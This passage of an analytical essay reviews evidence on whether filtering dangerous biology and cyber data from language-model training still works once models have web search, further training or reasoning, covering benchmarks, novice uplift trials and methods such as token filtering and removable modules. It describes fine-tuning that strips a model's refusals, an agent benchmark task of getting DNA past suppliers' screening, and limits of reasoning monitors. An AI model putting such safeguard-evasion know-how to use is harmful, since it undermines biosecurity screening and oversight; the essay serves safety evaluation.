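| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.276 | 0.483 | 0.207 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.378 | 0.383 | 0.005 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.519 | 0.631 | 0.112 |

Astra had the lowest starting score of the 15 models and gained less than average, while Kimi K3 had the highest and gained about the average amount. With so few models, the 95 per cent interval for the correlation between starting score and gain runs from about −0.77 to 0.12, so there may be no relationship.

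Even a firm correlation would be hard to interpret, because the starting score enters both quantities. Let A be a model's score without tools and B its score with them, so that the gain is B − A. A model that was unlucky on the first measurement has a low A, and its gain looks large for the same reason. If A and B vary equally across models and have a correlation of ρ with each other, then

correlation of A with (B − A) = −√((1 − ρ) / 2)

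If two sets of scores are equally spread out, the gain from the first to the second correlates negatively with the first unless the two sets are perfectly correlated. Suppose researchers ran one test twice without tools, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.65. The apparent gain would have a correlation of −0.42 with the first score, although nothing had changed between the runs.

The spread of the models' scores is a more direct check of whether tools close the gap between them. With tools, the standard deviation across models rises from 0.10 to 0.12. Without Fable 5, it falls by less than a tenth, which is too little to show that the gap closes.

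Strong models may also have had less room to improve. Wang and colleagues think the tools' feedback sets a ceiling, since a model that already knows what a tool would report gains nothing from using it. If so, weaker models would catch up on this test but might not on a harder one, where models had to work out more themselves.

The biggest problem is that these models come from eight developers and differ in size, training, skill with tools and willingness to answer. Opus 5 refused about four-fifths of the requests, so its score without tools is based only on the rest. A filtered model would differ from an unfiltered version of the same model mainly in one subject. It might gain more from tools than a generally weak model does, because it would still be good at using them, or it might gain less, because it would lack the background to interpret their output. We can't tell which from the correlation.

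### Agents compared with human experts

The DRYLAB tasks are narrow. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), from the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, tests longer tasks that require an agent to write and run its own code. The three tasks are programming a laboratory robot, planning how to assemble a DNA sequence from shorter pieces, and getting a sequence past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. The agents had programming tools for all three tasks and web search for two.

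For comparison, the researchers recruited experts with doctorates or equivalent experience in biology and at least two years of Python programming. They had up to five hours per task, could not use AI, and spent 175 hours in total.

| Task | Experts | Average expert score |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the assembly | 12 | 33% |
| Passing the suppliers' checks | 13 | 22% |
| Programming the robot | 9 | 20% |

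All eight models beat the median expert on the tasks they were willing to do. Claude Opus 4.6 got a perfect score in every run of the assembly task, and two other models did the same on the robot task. But some of the experts' mistakes were in programming, so the comparison partly measures programming skill rather than knowledge of biology.

Liu and colleagues compared models that already had tools against people, so their results don't show how much of the advantage came from the tools. The differences between tasks are more informative. The models did best where the methods are well documented, which is also where search can help a filtered model most. They did worst on the suppliers' checks, for which no published method existed. Filtering and search don't directly affect access to an unpublished method, because there is no document to leave out or find. Performance on such tasks depends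 on general reasoning and programming, which developers usually want to keep.

The robot task also shows that a model may fail to use a tool it has. In the computer-based test, the agents could check their code in a simulator, but OpenAI's o4-mini didn't always do so thoroughly. The researchers then had the model program a real robot, with a person passing back every error message until the code ran. The robot assembled harmless DNA in all three experiments, a higher success rate than in the simulated version. A tester who only makes a tool available could therefore underestimate what a persistent user would get from the same model.

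### gpt-oss and a web browser

OpenAI's gpt-oss is closer to a filtered model with search, because OpenAI reduced the biology in its training data and then tested it with a browser. It comes in two sizes, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives both models' scores on ordinary academic tests, with and without tools. The smaller model knows less. It answered 6.7 per cent of a set of short factual questions correctly without browsing, compared with 16.8 per cent for the larger one. If tools make up for missing knowledge, they should narrow the gap between the two models.

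The table shows the larger model's lead, in percentage points, on two tests. Humanity's Last Exam contains very difficult questions from many fields, and GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions. OpenAI ran each test at three settings that control how long the models reason.

| Test and reasoning setting | Gap without tools | Gap with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, low | 1.0 | 2.8 |
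| Humanity's Last Exam, medium | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, high | 4.0 | 1.7 |
| GPQA Diamond, low | 10.3 | 10.1 |
| GPQA Diamond, medium | 7.1 | 6.4 |
| GPQA Diamond, high | 8.6 | 6.7 |

On the harder exam, tools closed more than half of the gap between the two gpt-oss models when they reasoned at length, but widened it at the two lower reasoning settings. On GPQA, tools narrowed the gap slightly at all three settings. This fits the idea that searching can replace knowledge only if a model is good at using what it finds. The comparison is cleaner than the one across 15 unrelated models, but the smaller gpt-oss is also weaker in general, not just less knowledgeable, and differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

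For the dangerous subjects, the evidence comes from the worst-case test by Wallace and colleagues. OpenAI had filtered gpt-oss's training data and cut several biology datasets by about half. The researchers assumed an attacker who could spend at least a million dollars on computing but couldn't train a comparable model from scratch. They trained the larger gpt-oss model further, gave it a browser, and compared it with a version of o3 that doesn't refuse and with three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3.

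| Biology test | Expert score | Result for the altered gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions about biological threats | About 20% | Above the experts, below o3, level with the open models |
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | 80% for the experts' most common answers | Below the experts, one point above o3, level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | Below the experts and o3, slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
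| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | Below the experts and o3, above the open models |

SecureBio ran four further tests. On average, the altered gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached the High threshold, and OpenAI released it. One of its reasons was that other open models already scored at or near the same level on most of the tests. This reason is fairly robust, because the rival models had no browser and no extra training on at least some tests, so their true abilities were probably higher than their scores.

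Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the loss of the model's refusals and to the browser. They blocked websites that contained the answers to some of the tests. This was necessary to measure skill, but it means the scores leave out the easiest benefit of search, which is finding a page with the answer on it.

Browsing helped much less with cyberattacks. The altered model didn't try to browse in 74 per cent of attempts at hacking challenges, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4 per cent. Most failures came from generally poor ways of working, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach. A lack of information, which search could fix, apparently wasn't the main obstacle.

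### Did the reduced biology data make a difference?

Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model with similar scores on general tests. o4-mini did no better in biology, although the researchers had expected it to because OpenAI had not halved its biology data. After they had trained both models not to refuse, gpt-oss scored about as well in biology as its general ability would predict.

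This comparison gives little hope that a modest reduction in biology data will make a model less dangerous. But it doesn't show what removing the subject entirely would do, since a model may learn the same facts from the remaining half of the data. Because it tests halving biology data overall, it also doesn't isolate the effect of the reused GPT-4o filter for hazardous material, which OpenAI may have applied to o4-mini too.

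According to OpenAI, both models had browsing switched on for the long questions about biological threats. Equal scores could mean that halving the data had no effect, or that it had an effect and browsing made up for it. Testing both models without a browser would separate the two explanations. If o4-mini were clearly ahead without one, browsing would have erased its lead, and the retained reduction would be close to zero.

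Wallace and colleagues find the result somewhat reassuring, because an attacker who restored the missing biology data might gain little. But elsewhere in the paper they caution that many harmful abilities come from combining knowledge of the world, and that putting the filtered-out documents back could still make the model more capable than their own training did.

### Lowering cyber ability in 2026 models

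In its announcement of Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, Anthropic writes that it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's dangerous cyber capabilities during training, but it does not explain how. It also added safeguards that detect and block high-risk requests, and invited security professionals to apply for access for legitimate work.

Anthropic did publish results with tools. On CyberGym, in which an agent tries to reproduce known flaws in real software, Opus 4.7 scored 73.1 per cent in Anthropic's launch chart, only 0.7 points below the previous model, Opus 4.6, at 73.8. The same chart showed a larger fall, 4.4 points, on a test of web research, an ability Anthropic had not said it was trying to lower. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews new models in detail, also judged in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that the two models' cyber abilities were similar.

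Anthropic's effort may have worked even though the score stayed flat. Opus 4.7 was notably better than its predecessor at difficult programming, which would normally make a model better at finding software flaws too, and the training may have cancelled out that improvement. Testing this would require the score of an Opus 4.7 trained without the effort. Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3.1 Pro is more informative because it compared the model with a similar unfiltered version.

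The reduction, if there was one, may not have lasted long. Anthropic's system card for the next model, Opus 4.8, reports that without safeguards the model was somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most of the company's cyber tests. Opus 5, from July, may be a better example of a gap limited to dangerous capabilities. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5*, the model matches the company's more powerful Mythos 5 on many general tests but is weaker at cyber offence and biological threats, partly because Anthropic avoided relevant training. Anthropic reports that a later version, Mythos 5.1, substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all of its cyber tests. However, Mythos 5.1 is also newer and generally stronger, so it's unclear how much of this gap is due to the choice of training.

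Avoiding cyber training can't eliminate cyber ability. Anthropic didn't optimise Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, for cyber tasks, and writes that any such skill it has probably emerges from general capabilities. The company has relied on access controls for its strongest models. Anthropic (2026) describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as one model in two configurations, of which the general-use version has additional safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity.

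## How much does the model add to what a person could find alone?

The scores in those tests belong to models and agents, but the main safety policies are about what people can do with a model's help, and people can search the web too. O'Brien and colleagues relied on this in the *Deep Ignorance* footnote that O'Brien later withdrew. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. A filtered model doesn't know the dangerous material, so it has to search for it.
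2. Anything it finds is on the web, where a person could find it too.
3. Finding the material is the hard part, so a model adds little once a person has it.
4. A filtered model with search therefore gives little uplift over the web alone.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that finding the material is the hard part. It fails if a model also substantially helps people choose sources, understand them, plan and correct mistakes.

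The same reasoning applies to an unfiltered model. Much of its information on the subject came from web documents that a person could also find. If finding them is all that matters, the unfiltered model gives little uplift either, and its developer has little reason to filter anything. The exception is knowledge that no single search would return, because it is scattered across thousands of documents or isn't on the open web.

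Researchers can test the claim by giving two groups of people internet access and giving only one group a model as well. Anthropic did this on a small scale with Claude Opus 4, and two larger studies appeared in February 2026.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The trial used a virus that doesn't cause disease. The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how, and had them choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

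The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet. This group could search Google, watch YouTube and read forums, but not post questions. The other 77 had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being assigned to a group, and the staff who judged the results didn't know who was in which group.

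| Share who succeeded | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 62.5% | 79.7% |

The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Five people did so with the internet alone and four with models. The models seemed to help most with growing cells, and people who had them also succeeded at it about six days earlier. Among participants who attended regularly, the difference on this task was statistically significant, but the researchers made several such comparisons without correcting for how many they made, so one positive result isn't strong evidence.

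### What the null result can exclude

Nine successes are too few to show that the models made no difference. Hong and colleagues found that the success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting a novice's chance of finishing to about a quarter, or multiplying it by more than two and a half. They are also compatible with the effect the researchers assumed when planning the trial, which was a success rate of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them, a ratio of about 2.1. The researchers calculate that they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

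The result rules out more when expressed in percentage points. A standard calculation from the same counts puts the true difference between 10 points in favour of the internet group and 7 points in favour of the group with models. This rules out the gap of almost 22 points that the researchers had planned for and the 15 points that a panel of biology experts and skilled forecasters had predicted. A large ratio is still possible, because if the true rate with the internet alone were 4 per cent, multiplying it by 2.6 would add only about 6 points.

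The size of the ratio also matters for judging danger. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. Hong and colleagues' interval excludes a fivefold uplift for these novices using mid-2025 models, but it does not cover later models.

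Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimate that access to language models makes a novice about 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability of a positive effect at 85.5 per cent. The analysis is sensible, but it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered in advance, because they chose it after the trial. The estimate also can't simply be extended to longer projects. Multiplying three gains of 1.42 would give almost 2.9, but the same analysis estimates a gain of only 1.32 for the three core tasks together.

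The models appear slightly more helpful when partial progress is counted. Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A novice who gets further in eight weeks might finish in sixteen, though the researchers didn't test this.

The trial offers some support for the footnote's conclusion, but not for its reasoning. People with models submitted their first requests for DNA-assembly materials sooner, but took about as long as the other group to request the right ones. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video shows what careful handling looks like. If the models added little, it may be because finding instructions was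 apparently less of an obstacle for both groups than accuracy and manual skill.

Better users might have got more out of the same models. Two-fifths of the participants with models never uploaded an image, although a model can help interpret a photograph of a failed experiment. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, writes for the AI-testing research organisation METR (2026) that trials like this measure a model's ability and its users' skill together. He adds that other companies may take months to build useful tools on top of a new model. But succeeding in the trial was easier than succeeding in a real project, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and nobody had to combine the separate tasks.

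### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect when the work required no laboratory. The team, mainly from SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, gave 57 novices eight sets of biology tasks. Ten of the novices, with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology, answered written questions over two months, alternating between using models and having only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Most of them did one long task, either with or without models.

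Time limits ranged from an hour and a half for a single question to 13 hours for the longest task. People in the internet group had to avoid language models, including the AI summaries above search results. The others could use several leading models and Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes a report.

| Average score | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 5.1% | 27.7% |
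| Practical questions about human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| Planning the assembly of a DNA sequence | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long virology task, with the key paper supplied | 58.2% | 53.4% |

Zhang and colleagues report 4.16 times greater accuracy overall (interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds. After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5 per cent with the internet alone and just over 17 per cent with a model, or about three and a half times as high. That is still a big difference, and the internet group's low scores show how little a search engine alone helped. On virology problems, novices with models beat experts with web access, who scored 22.2 per cent, but the novices had up to 90 minutes per question and the experts at most 30.

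There are other reasons to treat the exact figure cautiously. Only ten people answered the written questions, and everyone knew whether they had access to models. Most of the ten were hourly staff who got no bonus for good answers. Zhang and colleagues point out that this gave them little reason to cheat, but it may also have given those without models little reason to keep searching.

The models alone often did better than the novices using them. On questions about molecular biology techniques, the best model scored 49.2 per cent by itself, while novices with models and the internet averaged 25.3 per cent. The model answered each question from a single prompt, so its weights probably already held much of the knowledge it used. Filtering might remove this kind of knowledge, but the result doesn't show how well search could replace it.

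### What the models did for people

The long virology task is the best test of the claim that finding the information is the hard part. Zhang and colleagues gave all participants the published paper describing the method they needed, and people with models did no better than people without them. The researchers suspect this was because participants could read about the method in the paper instead of having to search for it.

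If they are right, this supports the footnote's claim that a model adds little once a person has the right document. But it casts doubt on the previous step, that a person could find the document too. On most of the other tasks, participants weren't given the key source, and those with models did far better than those with a search engine. A novice may be able to find a paper in principle and still fail to find it in an afternoon. One task with about 15 participants can't settle this, especially since the researchers never ran it without the paper.

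Other evidence from the study suggests that models did more than find information. Zhang and colleagues used language models to label what participants had written about their work. They estimate that access to models raised the share of responses in which someone corrected a major error by 37 percentage points, with an interval of 6 to 67. They found no significant change in how often people did their own research, and conclude that correcting errors may explain the improvement better than gathering information does. The second result only weakly supports that conclusion, because people may do as much of their own research as before and still benefit from what a model finds. Participants most often said the most useful help was explaining concepts (35 per cent) or finding information (25 per cent), and only 12 per cent chose detecting errors.

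Missing background knowledge probably hurts a model's ability to detect errors more than its ability to find and explain an introductory paper. Filtering would then reduce uplift more if people mainly need help detecting errors than if they mainly need help finding and understanding sources.

### Why the two studies differ

The difference between the studies is probably not just chance. Zhang and colleagues' interval, converted to a ratio of scores, is roughly 2.4 to 5.3, which barely overlaps with the laboratory trial's range of 0.74 to 2.62 for a typical task.

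Hands-on skill is the most obvious explanation. A correct answer is enough for full marks on a written test, but in a laboratory somebody still has to carry out the procedure without contaminating the cells or losing the sample, and a model can't do this for them. The model's advice can also be wrong in ways that a written test doesn't catch.

Time may matter too. The laboratory participants had 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours, which is long enough for someone with only a search engine to find most of what they need. A model that mainly speeds up the search would therefore have less effect on who eventually succeeds. The earlier successes in growing cells fit this explanation.

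The choice of models explains very little of the difference between the two studies' results. Both used the leading models of roughly the same period, and the laboratory participants received GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 towards the end. The study with the newer models had the smaller effect. Skill at using the models is a more likely explanation, since some of Zhang and colleagues' participants had experience writing prompts and testing language models.

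### The missing group

All the models in both studies were unaltered, so the results show how much uplift there was to remove, not whether removal works. Let S(M) be the success rate of people who have the internet and a model M, and S(∅) the rate of people who have only the internet. With U for the unfiltered model and F for the filtered one, the share of the uplift that filtering removes is

[S(U) − S(F)] / [S(U) − S(∅)]

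The studies measured S(U) and S(∅), but not S(F). In the computer-based study, these were about 17 and 5 per cent, an uplift of about 12 percentage points. If novices with a filtered model and search had scored 14 per cent, filtering would have removed a quarter of the uplift. If they had scored 5 per cent, it would have removed all of it, and the footnote's conclusion would be right for that model. In the laboratory trial, the measured uplift on the core tasks was slightly negative, so the formula gives no useful answer because there was no measured uplift for filtering to remove.

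Developers still can't wait for evidence of uplift before they filter, because they have to choose the training data before the model exists, and a trial like Hong and colleagues' takes months. Righetti proposes running trials about twice a year and tightening a model's safeguards if the results are worrying. He limits this proposal to releases that a company can at least partly reverse, which excludes open-weight models.

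The missing group would have the internet and a filtered version of the same model, with the same search tools as the unfiltered version. Righetti writes that most of the laboratory trial's $1.9 million cost was fixed, and that adding another model is straightforward once the participants are there. Getting the right pair of models would be harder. The *Deep Ignorance* models are a matched pair, but they are too weak to be much use. Moonshot has compared filtered and unfiltered versions of a much stronger model, but it filtered out material on cyberattacks, not biology. A useful biology trial would probably need a large developer to train a pair or share one it already had.

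The trial would also need many more people, because the difference between two models is likely to be smaller than the difference between a model and no model. Hong and colleagues calculated that they needed about 75 people per group to detect a rise in the success rate from 18.8 to 40.4 per cent. If filtering removed half of that uplift, people with the filtered model would succeed 29.6 per cent of the time, and detecting the difference between the two models by the same statistical standard would take about 330 people per group. If success rates were as low as those in the actual trial, the groups would have to be far larger.

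Computer-based tasks are therefore a better place to start. Each participant can answer dozens of questions, switching between the internet alone, the filtered model and the unfiltered one, so differences between people affect the results less. Researchers could also supply the key paper for half of the questions, to distinguish difficulty finding information from a lack of background knowledge.

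## How much knowledge must be removed, and what does that cost?

If a filter removes only the most dangerous documents, a model with search can look up much of what they contained. To stop it from understanding what it finds, a developer would have to remove some of the underlying science too. In the beekeeping example, a model trained without information on mite treatments needs only a search or two to find it. To stop the model from understanding those pages, the developer would have to remove a good deal of insect biology and chemistry, which would make the model much less useful to vets and crop scientists.

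Even with the broad *Deep Ignorance* filter, models could still use an abstract on the removed subject, so a filter that prevented this would probably have to remove considerably more. Three projects with links to Anthropic have measured how much performance a model loses in other subjects after removal, though their main experiments tested models without tools.

### Anthropic's paired models

Chen and colleagues wanted to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data, so they first needed a program that could recognise it. They tried six methods, from matching a list of names to asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet whether a document broke a set of written rules. They had no labelled documents to test these methods on, so they used language models to write harmful and harmless ones. One version of the Sonnet method did best, with an F1 score of 0.96.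 (F1 combines the share of harmful documents a classifier flags with the share of flagged documents that are harmful, and 1 is perfect.) Running Sonnet over the whole training collection would have cost too much, so the team used a much smaller model trained for the task, which scored 0.94.

They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on everything and the other only on documents the classifier had passed. Both had the same number of documents, because the team drew the filtered set from a larger pool. On WMDP questions, the unfiltered model scored 33.7 per cent and the filtered one 30.8. Guessing scores 25, so the share of the margin over guessing that survived was

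(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The filter therefore removed a third of the margin, although the score fell by only 2.9 points. Each score has a reported error of ±0.4 points, so the reduction in the margin could range from about 25 to 41 per cent at the extremes of both.

At this setting, the filtered model was not significantly worse at prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge, or ordinary chemistry and biology questions. When the researchers made the filter too aggressive, performance in chemistry and biology fell most. Wei was worried about this loss, but the experiment provides little evidence of how much it would affect working scientists. The chemistry and biology questions came from MMLU, a general exam, and a model could keep its MMLU score while losing specialist knowledge that a virologist needs.

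The unfiltered model also had little dangerous knowledge, since it scored less than nine points above guessing. Chen and colleagues describe its size only as medium. They picked the setting after trying several, which may make the trade-off look slightly better than it would in a fresh test.

The filter worked less well when the team added a second check by a larger model to the small classifier. The filtered model then scored slightly higher on harmful questions than the unfiltered one. The team suspects that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones on which the larger model had done well. Developers therefore can't choose a filter by its accuracy on artificial examples, and they have to train another model to test it properly.

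Chen and colleagues concluded in August 2025 that filtering could make models safer without severely compromising their usefulness. Within months, Wei argued that enough filtering would probably sacrifice too much usefulness. These conclusions are compatible, because Chen and colleagues wanted to reduce dangerous capability without any measurable loss of usefulness, while Wei wanted a reduction large enough to rely on. To decide whether Wei was right, we would need to know how much biology a large model loses when a filter removes nearly all of its dangerous knowledge. Neither he nor Chen and colleagues give that figure. They also left for later work the question of how much of the reduction a user could reverse by putting information in the prompt.

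### Filtering words instead of documents

A more precise filter might remove more dangerous knowledge for the same loss of biology knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford label every token in the training data as medical or not, with medicine standing in for a dangerous subject. They then either mask the medical tokens, so the model reads them but isn't trained to predict them, or remove them by replacing them with a blank placeholder. Masking keeps sentences intact, but the model may still learn some medicine from them.

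Rathi and Radford tested models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, and measured the effect of filtering by how much less computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest models, it would need about 30 times less than a model trained with document filtering, and over 7,000 times less than one trained with token removal. Computing grows roughly with the square of model size in their training recipe, so document filtering leaves a model of 1.8 billion parameters about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model of 330 million. Token removal leaves it about as good as an unfiltered model of 22 million.

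The difference between 30 and 7,000 looks smaller on practical tests. With either kind of filtering, the models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. But token filtering made answers to open-ended health questions much worse than document filtering did, and many were incoherent or false.

Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, which is closely related to medicine, and had no visible effect on other sciences or the humanities. In a separate comparison, the researchers filtered out between 3 and 50 per cent of all tokens. For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering consistently preserved more biology knowledge than document filtering, but the most aggressive filters made the models worse at everything.

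Filtering could also make a model harder to control, since a model that knows nothing about a subject might not recognise questions it should refuse. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer others. The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in other refusals. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

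These results show that a developer can remove a broad subject quite cleanly. The same method is less certain to work on a narrow danger within a subject. Medicine has a distinctive vocabulary, whereas a paper on vaccine design and a paper useful for a weapon may share most of their terms. The method also depends on accurate labels. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled tokens, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective.

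Rathi and Radford did not supply the missing medical information in the prompt in their main experiments. They cite the *Deep Ignorance* result for that case and recommend using filtering alongside other safeguards.

### A removable module for each subject

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), the AE Studio and Anthropic method that uses a removable group of neurons for each sensitive subject. An earlier method, in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), also confined unwanted knowledge to weights that the developer could set to zero after training.

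GRAM adds several small modules to the main one in each layer of the model. If *h* is the layer's input, its output is

E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + m₃E₃(h) + m₄E₄(h) + m₅E₅(h)

E₁ is the main module and is always on. Each of the other four modules belongs to one subject, and its *m* is 1 if the developer keeps it and 0 if the developer deletes it. A single training run therefore gives 2⁴ = 16 possible configurations, whereas filtering would need a separate run for each.

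When the model trains on a virology paper, the main module and the virology module process it together, and the virology module always learns from it. Anthropic's plain-language summary describes the main module as frozen during this step, but in the main experiment the main module also learned from sensitive text about half of the time. Letting it learn from such text more often makes the complete model better at virology, but leaves more virology knowledge behind when the developer deletes the virology module.

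That experiment used a model of 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. The researchers measured how well the model predicted text, and converted the result into a compute ratio:

compute ratio = (training the unfiltered model needed to predict the text equally well) / (all of its training)

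A ratio of 1 means the two models are equally good, and 0.5 means the altered model is only as good as the unfiltered one was halfway through training. By this measure, deleting a module removed knowledge of its subject about as well as filtering did, and general performance stayed close to that of the unfiltered model.

The general score averages over web text, code and scientific papers from many fields, so it could easily hide a loss in a field close to virology, such as immunology. It also measures only text prediction, not practical work.

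GRAM clearly outperformed filtering when half of the training data was unlabelled. Filtering had to treat the unlabelled text as harmless, and the model's ratio on the removed subjects was 0.85, compared with 0.60 under GRAM. GRAM apparently did better because a module that has begun to specialise in a subject also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled text on it. No company can label its training data perfectly, so this tolerance of missing labels may be GRAM's most useful property.

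Its resistance to retraining is less well established. The simulated attacker had about half a million tokens of text on each subject, compared with about 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues expect that more data would restore some of the lost ability.

Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will. According to *GRAM momentum edition*, a newsletter from AE Studio, the company that developed the method, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei has called it one promising way to make open-weight models safer. A developer could delete the sensitive modules before publishing the weights. But connecting the resulting model to a search engine would have much the same effect as connecting a filtered model to one. GRAM makes it cheaper to offer several versions of a model, but a scientist who gets the version without virology still doesn't have a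 model with that knowledge.

### Where dangerous and ordinary science overlap

It can be hard to separate a subject from general knowledge. In one harmless experiment, Roland and colleagues trained small models on children's stories and removed certain topics, including deadlines. A model that had never trained on stories about deadlines still had a compute ratio of 0.65 on them, because predicting such a story mostly takes knowledge common to all children's stories.

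Deeb and Roger's definition of removal can make the problem precise. Let *Y* be a dangerous fact, *G* the general science that the developer wants to keep, and *θ* the weights of the finished model. If the weights contain all of *G*, they carry at least as much information about *Y* as *G* does:

I(θ, Y) ≥ I(G, Y)

Complete removal requires the left side to be zero, which is possible only if *G* gives no clue to *Y*. The founding year of the World Health Organization meets this condition, because knowing biology doesn't help anyone guess it. But cell biology rules out most of the ways a particular virus could enter a cell, so a developer who wanted to remove every trace of how it does so would have to remove some cell biology too.

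In practice, developers don't need to remove every trace of relevant knowledge. A model can hold enough information to determine an answer and still be unable to work it out, just as a student can know the rules of chess without knowing how to find the best move. How much general science a developer must remove therefore depends on how well the model reasons, and a filter that is adequate for one model may remove too little for its successor.

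Some researchers would leave the hazardous knowledge in place to avoid losing useful knowledge along with it. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes putting a special marker in front of hazardous sentences during further training, to keep the model useful for science while teaching it what to refuse. This protects neighbouring knowledge but gives up the main advantage of removal because, as Chen and colleagues point out, models trained with similar markers still learn the harmful material, and a jailbreak might bring it out. Refusals are also complicated by the overlap between hazardous and useful knowledge. According to *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of refusals in biology, developers can refuse broad categories of biology and obstruct research, or permit more and risk helping with misuse.

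### Rebuilding missing knowledge by reasoning

In an online discussion of Roland and colleagues' work, a reader asked whether removal will still be useful once models can re-derive whatever knowledge they lack. The same doubt applied to the perfect filter, and it applies even if a model can't search the web. If the doubt is justified, the only remedy would be to remove the general science too.

Whether a model can recover removed knowledge by reasoning depends on the kind of knowledge. A model that had learned chemistry and microbiology but had never read about bread could work out that yeast turns sugar into gas, that the gas makes dough rise, and that warmth speeds this up to a point. It couldn't work out how long a particular dough needs at a particular temperature, because somebody has to measure that. Laboratory work depends on many details that have to be measured, so reasoning alone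 probably can't replace everything a filter removes.

A model can do more with reasoning and search together than with either alone. If it can work out why dough rises, it can also work out that the dough needs time to rise, and then search for how long. A developer could miss this combined ability by testing a filtered model's reasoning only without search, and its search only on questions that need little reasoning.

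The closest experimental evidence comes from models trained on protein sequences instead of text. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained such models with and without viral proteins in the data. In one test, the models ranked changes to a protein by their effect, and the researchers compared the rankings with laboratory measurements. The table shows how much the correlation improved between the smallest model, with 8 million parameters, and the largest, with 3 billion.

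| Training data | Improvement on viral proteins | Improvement on other proteins |
|---|---|---|
| All proteins | 0.196 | 0.232 |
| No viral proteins | 0.071 | 0.231 |

The filtered models trained on no viral proteins, yet they got 36 per cent of the improvement that unfiltered models made on them (interval 13 to 60 per cent). They must have got it from patterns that viral proteins share with others. Filtering still prevented most of the improvement, and it barely reduced performance on other proteins.

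The average also hides large differences between virus families. Most of the measured loss came from one family, and for two others the filtered model did almost as well as the unfiltered one.

This shows that general training can partly make up for a missing subject, at least in specialised models. That a language model can reconstruct a missing subject by deliberate reasoning remains a conjecture. Deeb and Roger's retraining test can't settle the question, because they chose facts that a model couldn't infer from one another.

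A language model can also call specialist models like these as tools, so filtering biology out of the language model would do little to limit what an unfiltered protein model can compute for it. Developers of specialist models usually publish the weights, and Maiwald and colleagues estimate that further training on the missing proteins could restore the lost performance for about $80 of computing or less.

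Someone in the online discussion replied that removal would still be worthwhile, because a model that has to reconstruct a subject must first read a lot of material, which takes computing and gives the host a chance to notice. Rathi and Radford similarly argue that if a filtered model has to reason through a removed subject at length in writing, a classifier has much more text to check than if the model simply gave the answer. This is an advantage for a hosted model, provided that the host reads the reasoning and the reasoning reflects what the model is doing. For an open-weight model, the only remaining obstacle is the extra computing, which is likely to be small compared with the computing used for training.

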